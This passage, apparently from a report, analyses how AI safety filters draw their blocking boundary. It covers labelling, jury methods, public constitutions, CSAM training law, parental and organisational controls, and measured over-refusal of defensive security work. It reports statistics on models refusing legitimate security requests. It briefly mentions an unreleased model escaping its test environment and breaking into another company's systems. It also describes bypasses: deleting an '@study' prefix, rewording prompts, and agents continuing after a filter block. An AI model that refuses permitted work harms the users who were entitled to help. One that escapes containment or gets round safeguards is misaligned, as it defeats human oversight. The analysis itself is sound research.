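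In August 2026 Anthropic used this method to change which biology requests its classifier blocks on Fable 5. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. The retrained classifier allowed most questions about lab results and symptoms but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. The biologists who commented could object to specific sentences in the constitution, which they could not have done with a classifier trained only on labels.

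### Reading the policy at the moment of decision

A third method does not need training examples for each new policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available reasoning models, takes a written policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A developer can move the boundary by editing the policy, without retraining. OpenAI recommends the method for new or fast-changing risks and for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier. Cybersecurity often involves such risks, because a newly published flaw can change what is dangerous within a day.

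OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy on its hardest test, in which a model had to judge each item under several policies at once and an answer counted only if every verdict was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, slightly ahead of the much bigger GPT-5 reasoning model at 43.2%. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based both safeguard models, scored 52.2%.

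The test that produced these low scores is harsh. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If it used ten and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.5% of the time on each would get all ten right only about 46% of the time. On two ordinary moderation tests, the safeguard models scored about 83% and 80% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model. Reasoning is also slow and needs a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing.

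A model that reads the policy still needs labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, so when the policy is ambiguous, the experts' interpretation is likely to shape the model's decision.

### Whose judgement a filter learns

With only a few labellers per item, a developer can't tell whether a disagreement reflects carelessness or a real difference of opinion. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, therefore collected far more labels than usual. They took 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and asked 123 Americans to rate the chatbot's last reply in every one. They recruited raters from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups to compare the groups' ratings. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single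 "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104.

Trust and safety experts rated the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts rated 30% of all the conversations unsafe when the crowd rated them safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A filter that copied the crowd would therefore have let through about 105 conversations that the experts would have stopped. This doesn't show that the crowd was wrong, because the experts write the rating guidelines and may have applied them more strictly. But a company that replaces its experts with the public should expect a different boundary, and in this case a looser one.

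Three years later, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used the same ratings to ask why people disagreed. For each rater they trained a small set of readable rules that imitated that person's labels, then compared these with rules that imitated the experts'. They found three causes:

- **Mistakes about the task.** Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply.
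- **Gaps in the policy.** Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't settle either case.
- **Different values.** When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly steered the conversation towards Mount Everest, millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe.

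Better training would fix the mistakes and clearer text would fill the gaps, but neither would resolve a disagreement about values. A majority vote handles all three the same way. However, Oesterling and colleagues used ratings from all 123 people, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo's team had dropped, so careless rating may explain some of the patterns.

Age and background may matter less than these comparisons suggest. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100, many of them chosen because they were borderline. One request that divided the raters asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% counting combinations of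 traits. This is partly because the requests differed from one another much more than the raters did.

Individuals still had consistent views of their own. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. The error was about 25 points when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. So a developer who wants to capture a range of opinion should probably have each person label many items rather than rely on recruiting a few people from each group.

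### When a majority and a minority disagree

Suppose 100 people, ten of whom work in security, label the engineer's request for code that exploits a flaw in her own product.

| Labellers | Block | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| 90 people with no security background | 54 | 36 |
| 10 security professionals | 2 | 8 |
| Everyone | 56 | 44 |

The majority label is "block", although the people who know most about such requests would allow it by four to one. A classifier trained only on the majority label would have no information about their disagreement with the majority.

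*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to make the choice of labellers explicit. It used about 107,000 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280, to train a model that predicts how each of those people would rate a new comment. Whoever runs the filter then specifies a jury, say six women and six men. The software fills the seats repeatedly with different raters who fit the description, predicts each jury's verdict, and takes the median.

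Apply this to the engineer's request with a twelve-seat jury. If k seats go to security professionals, the expected number of votes to block is

0.6 × (12 − k) + 0.2 × k = 7.2 − 0.4k

With one professional on the jury, which roughly matches professionals' share of the labellers, about 6.8 jurors are expected to vote to block and the engineer's request fails. With three, the expected vote is evenly split. With four, the expected vote to block falls to 5.6 and she gets her code. Nobody's opinion changes between these cases, so whoever allocates the seats decides the outcome.

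Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members implied by the original dataset, and they changed 14% of the filter's decisions. The method also predicted individual raters' scores much better than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05 on a five-point scale. A company that uses it has to say whose judgement counts, which is better than following a majority without examining who is in it. But a model guesses each juror's vote without the juror reading the comment, and for most jurors the guess is based on a few dozen of their labels at most.

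It also isn't obvious that the security professionals' judgement should prevail. They understand the request better than anyone, but they are also the people most harmed when a filter blocks it, and a hospital may be harmed when the filter doesn't. A jury judging requests for exploit code should probably include people who run the systems that attackers target.

Oesterling's team suggests another way to protect minorities: adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's. However, these added rules can only mark content as more unsafe, so the combined filter would block whatever any group objects to. A group that wants less blocking, such as security professionals, would gain nothing.

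### Asking the public for rules

Members of the public can also help write the policy. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything that training couldn't achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

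To avoid simple majority rule, they sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

There were two groups. If 95% of one and 40% of the other agree with a statement, its score is only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40), even if the first group is large enough that most people overall agree. The researchers kept the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cut-off at about 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have narrowly missed it, with a score of 0.72.

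About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did about as well on language and mathematics. It was also sometimes less likely to refuse without good reason. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

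This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable principles, but weaker evidence that they can draw a blocking boundary, because principles such as choosing the "most friendly" response don't specify how a filter should handle exploit code. The participants didn't decide how to resolve conflicts between principles, so that was left to the model. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Public approval of the text is therefore weak evidence of what the model will refuse.

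### What labels leave out

A person who labels a request as harmful almost never finds out whether anyone came to harm. The label is an opinion that combines two judgements the cost rule keeps separate: how likely the request is to be harmful, and how bad a miss would be compared with a wrongful block. Suppose ten labellers all think a request has a 2% chance of being harmful. Five think a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, so they would block anything above 1%, and they vote to block this request. The other five think a miss is 9 times as bad, so they would block only above 10%, and they vote to allow it. A developer might misread the even split as a 50% chance of harm. The developer also can't reduce its safety margin later by changing the ratio, because each labeller has already applied their own.

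A classifier trained on old labels repeats their errors. If raters mark a polite refusal as unsafe because the user was rude, the classifier learns to block polite refusals. Using AI models as labellers doesn't solve this. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label one safety dataset, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. A developer who picks one of them as its labeller also adopts that model's standard for what is unsafe, probably without knowing what that standard is.

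A learned boundary is also hard to appeal. In Caputo's account, a judge gives reasons, and later judges can use them or explain why their own case differs. A classifier gives the engineer a score, such as 0.83, but no reasons she can dispute, and she can't see the examples that produced it. Reasoning models do better because they write out an explanation, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy the model was given. Anyone hearing an appeal would have to check the verdict against the policy and treat the model's explanation as a hint.

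### Training data that is illegal to hold

None of these ways of gathering judgements works for CSAM. Showing the images to a thousand members of the public would be a crime and would violate the children again. Generating artificial examples, as Anthropic does for chemical weapons, is also illegal in most circumstances.

Only a few kinds of organisation can lawfully train classifiers on real child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the United States, a platform that finds apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and preserve what it reported for a year. Since 2024 it may keep the material longer to reduce online child exploitation. That purpose plausibly covers building classifiers, though the statute doesn't mention them. British law provides a defence for people who need to handle such images to prevent or investigate crime, and the Internet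 Watch Foundation's analysts work under an agreement between police and prosecutors about how to apply it. Academic researchers usually have no exemption, so some have given their code to police, who ran it on seized images and returned only the results.

A large platform can therefore learn from the abuse it finds in its own traffic, while a start-up has to rely on someone else's classifier, such as Thorn's or the one OpenAI released in November. Outsiders also find it harder to check how well classifiers work and why they fail. For instance, independent researchers could not examine OpenAI's training images to find out why its classifier missed more of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children.

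Developers without lawful access may try to combine two classifiers that they can train legally. One detects nudity, and learns from adult pornography. The other estimates age, and learns from ordinary photographs. The filter blocks an image when both scores are high. This sounds sensible, but it fails in several predictable ways:

- A toddler in the bath is both naked and obviously a child. The filter flags the picture that the parent took for a doctor with great confidence, because neither score measures whether the image is sexual.
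- An age estimator that is often wrong by two or three years can't separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and it has little to work with if the face is hidden.
- Abuse images need not show nudity. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court held that pictures of clothed girls could be child pornography.
- A picture may contain a naked adult and a clothed child. Both scores are then high even if the two are strangers on a beach.

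Improving the two classifiers would fix only some of this. The law forbids the sexual depiction of a child, and a classifier has to learn to recognise that from examples or from people who have seen them.

### Text for the core and examples for the edges

Labels are opinions, but supporters of learning can fairly reply that a written policy is an opinion too, usually that of fewer people. Labels also show disagreement that a confidently worded policy hides. Developers could also collect better labels from confirmed outcomes, such as when an investigation links an account to a real attack or a reviewer confirms that a blocked customer was doing honest work. Raters could not have supplied this information. Such cases are scarce and over-represent attackers who got caught, but a few hundred of them could show where raters guess wrong.

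The objection about appeals is harder to answer with data alone, and it is the best reason to combine the two approaches. Existing systems already partly do this. Anthropic generates examples from a text, and OpenAI trains a policy-reading model on experts' verdicts. A fuller version would put the core of the boundary in writing and not subject it to a vote. The text would forbid CSAM and ransomware and state what users are entitled to, such as help investigating an intrusion or an answer about recovering from self-harm.

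Examples would then settle what the text leaves open. They would be labelled by people with relevant knowledge, such as security professionals and hospital IT staff for exploit code, or clinicians and people who have recovered from self-harm for questions about it. Each labeller would give a short reason and estimate the likelihood of harm separately from its severity, so that the developer could adjust the safety margin without starting again.

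The developer could publish a selection of decided cases, as courts do, and rerun the filter on all of them whenever it changed the policy text or retrained the classifier. It would have to keep some cases secret, because attackers would study the published ones. But the engineer could point to a published case that resembled hers, which would give a reviewer a better basis for comparison than a score. When the labellers split 56 to 44, the people who write the policy would have to decide the case themselves, add their decision to the text and give their reasons.

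## The case for letting users, parents and organisations choose

When labellers split 56 to 44 in favour of blocking a request for exploit code, a service may not need a single answer, because each group could have the filter it prefers. Supporters of user choice think most decisions about what to block should work this way. A service would block clearly illegal material for everybody. Beyond that, adults would set their own filters, parents their children's, and organisations their staff's.

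The main reason to let users, parents and organisations choose is that the people closest to a request know most about it. An engineer knows that her company owns the product she wants to attack, and her manager can quickly confirm it, while the AI developer sees only the text of the request. The engineer and her manager also have more reason to fix a filter that wrongly stops her, because they lose an afternoon's work and the developer loses very little.

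People also want different things. YouGov found that 55% of Americans think it is a bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools at all. Fathers were twice as likely as mothers (24% against 12%) to expect AI to do more good than harm for parenting, so parents in the same household may disagree.

The cost rule shows why a single threshold serves such people badly. Suppose one family thinks a miss is as bad as a needless block, so it would block anything with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. Another thinks a miss is nine times as bad, so it would block anything above 10%. A shared threshold of 25% blocks too much for the first family and too little for the second, and moving it closer to what one wants moves it further from what the other wants. Separate settings would suit both, and classifiers that read a written policy make these fairly easy to provide, because each customer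 can supply its own rules.

### Filters at the receiving end

The US Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). The case concerned the Child Online Protection Act, under which anyone who knowingly posted commercial material "harmful to minors" on the web could be fined $50,000 and jailed for six months. Publishers had a defence if they restricted minors' access, for instance by asking for a credit card. Five of the nine justices voted to keep the law on hold because filters on families' own computers seemed a less restrictive way to protect children.

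Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that filters restrict speech at the receiving end, while the Act restricted it at the source for everybody. With filters, adults without children would not have to identify themselves, parents could switch the filter off for their own use, and no publisher would risk prison. Filters might also work better. One witness estimated that 40% of the material came from abroad, where American law had little force, and minors who had their own credit cards could pass a credit card check. A commission appointed by Congress gave filters effectiveness scores of 6.5 to 7.4, compared with 5.9 for adult ID checks and 5.5 for credit cards.

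Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, replied that filters already existed when Congress passed the Act, yet children were still seeing pornography. Filters let some of it through, cost about $40, and blocked innocent pages, including some about the Quakers. They also relied on parents having time to supervise. At least 5 million children were home alone at some point each week, and many others spent afternoons with friends whose parents were more lenient.

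Kennedy was persuasive about the burden on adults. He had much less evidence that filters protect children better, since nobody had shown the trial court how often filters made mistakes. The ruling was also preliminary and left the government free to prove its case at trial. Under the looser test in the 2025 Texas case, the state did not have to show that parental filters would work less well.

A year before *Ashcroft*, the US Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc* (2003) upheld a law requiring libraries that took certain federal funds to install filters. Kennedy agreed with the result, but on a condition. He saw "little to this case" if a librarian would unblock a page or switch off the filter for any adult who asked, "without significant delay". The law allowed this, although one of the two funding programmes the Court described let libraries disable the filter only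 for adults.

Kennedy's condition is a good test for any filter that users did not set themselves. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter fails it, because users can't ask anyone to lift the block on a particular request.

### What parents can set

Parents now have some control over AI chat services. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which a parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if both agree. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced an additional switch for Study Mode, which guides a student through a problem instead of just answering it. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

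Most of these settings turn features on or off. Only one adjusts how the model handles sensitive subjects, and it covers graphic content, viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay and extreme beauty ideals together. A parent therefore can't allow war photographs without also allowing extreme beauty ideals. The protections are on by default, and since the launch described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), they apply to anyone the system estimates to be under 18, whether or not a parent's account is linked.

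Meta offers slightly more choice. Instagram's default setting for teenagers follows film ratings for ages 13 and up. According to Meta, parents can choose a stricter setting, and a teenager needs a supervising parent's permission for a looser one. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) also announced a way to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters. In both companies' products, parents choose among a few settings that the company has defined.

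Parents also receive some information about their teenagers' conversations with AI. They can't read a teenager's ChatGPT conversations, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes, but OpenAI may alert them if its reviewers see signs of acute distress. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) describes a list that shows parents the topics their teenager has raised with Meta's assistant in the past week.

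### How many people use the controls

There is little good public data on how many families use parental controls. Meta reports that the number of American teenagers enrolled in supervision more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give the total. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky wrote that outsiders don't know how many ChatGPT accounts are linked. They also argued that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

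A survey of American and Australian families by the Family Online Safety Institute, an industry-backed nonprofit, is more encouraging. FOSI (2026) found that 49% of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the phone, while 68% had at least one household rule about using it. In families that used controls, more than 80% of parents and children said the controls worked. But a phone control may only limit screen time, so we can't infer from the 49% figure how many parents have adjusted an AI filter.

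Take-up of optional settings can be much lower than that. Internal Meta documents shown at a trial in August 2026 put take-up of Take a Break, an Instagram reminder to stop scrolling, at 1.8%. Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, reached 8.7%. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that Meta had advertised that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them, without mentioning how few had set them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that use had since improved significantly.

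Neither tool filters content, but both illustrate a general problem with defaults. If 9% of people change a setting, whoever chose the default has decided for the other 91%. Supporters of choice can answer, with some justification, that the people who change a setting are probably those the default suits worst, and that the rest may be content. But a former Meta data scientist testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find, so low take-up doesn't show that people were happy without it. Parents who have no time to look for a setting haven't meaningfully chosen the default.

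The controls also have to work. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent accounts. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Parents who rely on alerts that don't arrive may be worse off than if they knew there were none. Testers could also leave study hours that a parent had set by deleting the prefix "@study" from a message.

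### When parents and children disagree

Parental choice overlooks differences between the interests of parents and children. Children ask AI models about things they may not want to discuss at home. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 9 to 17, 57% of those who used AI had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. Most children would still go to an adult first with a health question, but about 12% would go to a chatbot first, including 27% of those who used AI every day.

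In FOSI's survey, nine in ten children said they could talk to their parents if something online made them feel unsafe. But in Common Sense Media's survey, only a third of the children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot had told a trusted adult. The surveys covered different children and used different questions, but the gap suggests that children who feel able to tell someone often don't.

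A filter under the parents' control could cut off help for a gay teenager with hostile parents, or a girl whose stepfather abuses her. Monitoring can also endanger such children. Meta shows parents a topic even when its assistant declined to answer, so a parent could learn something of what a child asked about even though the child got no help. The topics are broad categories, such as "mental health", which limits what parents can infer. OpenAI sends distress alerts to the linked parent, who may be the cause of the distress.

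The best reply is to prevent parents from blocking some answers. A child should always be able to learn about puberty and sexuality, and how to report abuse, reach a helpline and recover from self-harm. This is consistent with Mill's exception for children, which lets adults protect a child from harm but gives no parent a right to hide abuse. However, someone has to write a single list of these answers for every family, and parents will disagree most about whether it should include sexuality. Letting users choose therefore reduces the dispute over what should be decided centrally, but doesn't end it.

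Existing products provide some of this protection, partly because their controls are limited. A parent can turn off image generation in ChatGPT but has no setting that makes it refuse questions about sexuality.

### Security teams and their own filters

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, accepted that AI models need safeguards but argued that the organisations using them should have the final say over their own filters, which it called "operational sovereignty". Otherwise, a developer's policy change can suddenly disrupt a security team's routine work.

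Its main example was an incident in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The switch delayed the response, and switching would have been harder for most companies because hosting such models isn't their business.

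Cisco Talos described four ways for other organisations to get the same freedom.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Own hardware | The organisation runs a model itself and writes the policy | High cost, long waits for chips, scarce expertise |
| Rented hosting | It runs a model of its choice on a provider's machines, without the provider's filters | Dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared machines may bring the filters back |
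| Fallback | Software sends whatever the main model refuses to a smaller, unfiltered one | The two models may read a request differently |
| Shared model | An industry group pays for a model and governs it | Members must agree on rules, and may all need it at once |

Falling back to an open model after a refusal resembles Anthropic's arrangement for Fable, except that the weaker model has no filter. The security team then loses only the difference in ability between the two models, which Cisco Talos thinks has become small. Two separate questions are how often refusals disrupt real security work and how much attackers gain from the same open models.

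### Harm to outsiders

A parent who sets a filter badly mostly harms their own child, but an organisation's mistake can harm strangers. An employee may misuse the model, or a thief may use a stolen account to attack a hospital. The fallback makes a stolen account more dangerous because it sends the unfiltered model exactly the requests that the main model refused.

The cost rule shows how this distorts an organisation's choice. If it bears the whole cost C of a wrongful block but only a share s of the harm H from a miss, its own interests favour blocking when the chance of harm, p, is high enough that

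p > C / (C + s·H)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, an organisation that bears all the harm from its misses would block content that is more than 1% likely to be harmful. One that bears a tenth of that harm would block only above about 9%, and one that bears none of it would never block anything.

Supporters of organisational control can reasonably propose raising s, the share of the harm that the organisation bears. A contract or statute could make the organisation pay for damage done through its account and require it to keep logs so that investigators can trace the damage. A shared model is promising because it would also raise s. If a group of hospitals ran one, a thief who stole a member's account might well attack another member, so the group would bear more of the harm than a single company would.

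A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that blocking only what is clearly illegal works tolerably well for CSAM but not for code, because very little code is clearly illegal in itself. Taken literally, the rule would let any customer switch off the block on writing ransomware. In cybersecurity, this position needs either a longer list of things to block for everybody or a check on which organisations get to choose.

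### What the three people would get

The engineer benefits most from letting organisations choose, because her employer knows what she is working on, allows exploit code for her team, and keeps a log. A freelancer is a harder case because she has no employer to vouch for her. If she can loosen the filter herself, an impostor can too. Otherwise, she still has to ask the developer for verified access.

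When parents control the filter, whether a 15-year-old can find out how people recover from self-harm depends on the setting their parents chose or, more probably, on a default their parents never looked at. A protected list of topics that no setting can block would ensure they got an answer. Whether the parents should also get an alert is a harder question. Many would want to know and would help, but a teenager who expects an alert may not ask at all. For a question about recovery, with no sign of immediate danger, the service should answer without alerting the parents.

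Letting users choose their own filter settings would do almost nothing for a parent who photographs a child for a doctor. No service could let users switch off its CSAM filter, since abusers would be the first to do so, and some abusers are parents. Letting organisations choose might help a little. A clinic could run its own upload page for patients' photographs and have medical staff review anything a classifier flags, because they would know why the picture was taken.

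## What over-blocking costs security work and what blocking prevents

The argument for letting organisations run their own filters depends on two factual claims: that refusals often disrupt honest security work, and that attackers can get similar help from unfiltered models. Researchers have measured the disruption, though their most detailed study covers models from 2024. The second claim is harder to test because developers hold much of the data and have published little of it.

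### Refusals at a student defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI studied 2,390 requests from people who were certainly defenders. The requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer.

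The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 6.6%. The rate also varied with what the students asked and how they phrased it.

| Kind of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Contains an attack word such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack word | 11.2% |
| Mentions authorisation, such as being on the "blue team" (the defenders) | 21.8% |
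| Doesn't mention authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (closing off weak points in a system's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Students who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning permission may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

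To test this, the team reworded the requests that mentioned authorisation to remove the mention, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, a student asked for a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds, "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused, but it helped when the aim was reworded as "to enhance our skills".

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the fall amounts to roughly ten requests, and a chat model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Campbell and colleagues don't report resubmitting the original wording for comparison. The password program would also be useful to a thief, so a careful written policy might well block it. Some of the 12.2% may therefore be refusals that a developer would defend, even though every student was honest.

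### Why a list of attack words predicts so little

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of the eleven words on the team's list and 11.2% of those that didn't, which suggests that they react to particular words. But the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the requests, or some 120, contained a listed word. Those requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. The other seven-eighths of refusals were for requests with none of the words.

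Campbell and colleagues then trained simple predictors to guess, from different kinds of information, which requests the models had refused. They scored each predictor by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". If one picks a refused request and an answered one at random,

AUC = P(the refused request gets the higher score)

with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

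A predictor that used only attack words and mentions of authorisation scored 0.572. The word list alone would score about 0.5 + (0.12 − 0.04)/2 = 0.54, because it matches about 12% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones and can't rank the rest.

A predictor that used embeddings scored 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The question "how does this persistence mechanism work?" contains none of the eleven words, but it is close in meaning to a request for malware that survives a restart, and an embedding can capture that. Refused requests also clustered together. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten nearest neighbours of an answered one.

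Campbell and colleagues infer that models refuse whatever is close in meaning to harmful content. That fits the results, but the team never measured how close the requests were to any harmful text, and embeddings also reflect vocabulary outside the team's list of eleven words. If the inference is right, deleting words from a blocklist won't fix the problem, and a defender can't reliably avoid refusals by choosing her words carefully.

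### How far the study's numbers carry

The models date from 2024, and their refusals came from training. Many of the blocks that security workers complained about in 2026 came from separate classifiers, so the 12.2% figure is not an estimate for Fable 5 or Astra. The figure also comes from single messages, so it doesn't cover the long tasks AI agents now carry out, in which one refusal can spoil hours of work.

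The team detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases, including "could be used for", which also appears in helpful explanations. Three of the authors read 200 answers and counted 35% as refusals, while the phrase search flagged 50% of the same answers. The two methods agreed on 80% of them, so the search wrongly flagged about 35 of its 100 answers and missed about 5 refusals among the other 100.

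Campbell and colleagues therefore call their rates upper bounds, but their overall rate may not be too high. Most of the 2,390 answers were not flagged, so even a 5% miss rate among them could offset the false flags. If the sample's error rates held throughout, the true rate would be 0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05, or about 12.3%, almost the same as the 12.2% flagged. The comparisons between kinds of request are less reliable, because a helpful answer about malware is more likely to contain a warning phrase than one about reading logs.

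Except for the rewording test, the comparisons are also observational. Students who wrote "exploit" were probably asking for different things from students who didn't. Some groups are also very small. The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, is for requests with both an attack word and a mention of authorisation. Based on the published percentages, that group had only about ten requests, of which about five were refused.

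### Measurements on 2026 models

Most newer tests were designed to measure hacking ability and encountered the filters only incidentally. *MobileCybench* (2026) asked AI agents to find flaws in apps and prove that they could trigger them. Anthropic's filters interrupted 66 runs by two agents built on Claude Code, some more than once. In 11 of those runs, the agent triggered the flaw anyway, because it had already saved its exploit or continued after the block. The paper doesn't estimate how the agents would have scored without the filter.

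*CyberDualEval* (2026) is more useful for judging a blocking boundary because it records refusals separately for each phase of a task, such as analysing a flaw and then exploiting it. It counts a handoff by Opus 5.5's cyber filter to the older Opus 5 as a refusal. The benchmark tests whether refusals become more common as the work gets closer to a usable weapon, which is what a dual-use policy is supposed to achieve, but it sets no single correct refusal rate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also scores models on both refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, but for general safety rather than cybersecurity.

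The clearest figures for Fable 5 come from companies and researchers who tested it in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results.

| Test | Effect of Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful work | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions refused |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks refused |
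| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% refused |

Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions the filter blocked, the two models together scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals counted every refusal as wrong, Fable 5 alone scored 55.56% and came 94th. Opus must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions in Fable's place.

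That fall is weak evidence about security work, because GPQA covers biology, chemistry and physics, and Anthropic had knowingly accepted many false positives in biology at launch. The filter's effect on users depended heavily on the fallback. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically, so their users might barely have noticed the filter on these questions, while developers who called the model directly and hadn't turned the fallback on got no answer. On Vals's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average over many subjects can hide a filter that blocks almost all of one profession's requests.

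For that profession, the most important figure is Vals's "nearly 100%", but it comes from test questions, and real security workers also write reports, fix bugs and read documentation. The figure also predates the stricter July classifier and the later updates that, according to Pogorelec, removed more than half of Fable's blocks.

### Complaints about Fable 5 and Codex

Complaints can show what kinds of mistake a filter makes, but not how often it makes them, because people rarely report the requests that worked. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, who complained that Fable 5 refused anything loosely connected with security, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

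Other users filed bug reports on Claude Code's public issue tracker. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes one user whose sessions nearly all switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing the CV of an "Application Security Architect". According to *False Positives*, a report from July, words such as "unsafe" and "hook" in a project's files could set off the filter. Both are everyday programming terms. "Unsafe" is a keyword in the Rust language, and a hook is code that runs when something else happens. None of these blocks was intended under Anthropic's four categories.

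OpenAI's coding tool Codex drew similar complaints. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blogger counted at least ten substantial reports of false positives filed between April and July 2026 by people doing system administration, maintaining their own code or defending networks. One of these users called the app "operationally unusable" for defensive work. Ten is very few for a widely used product, and the blogger's account of how the classifier works is partly guesswork.

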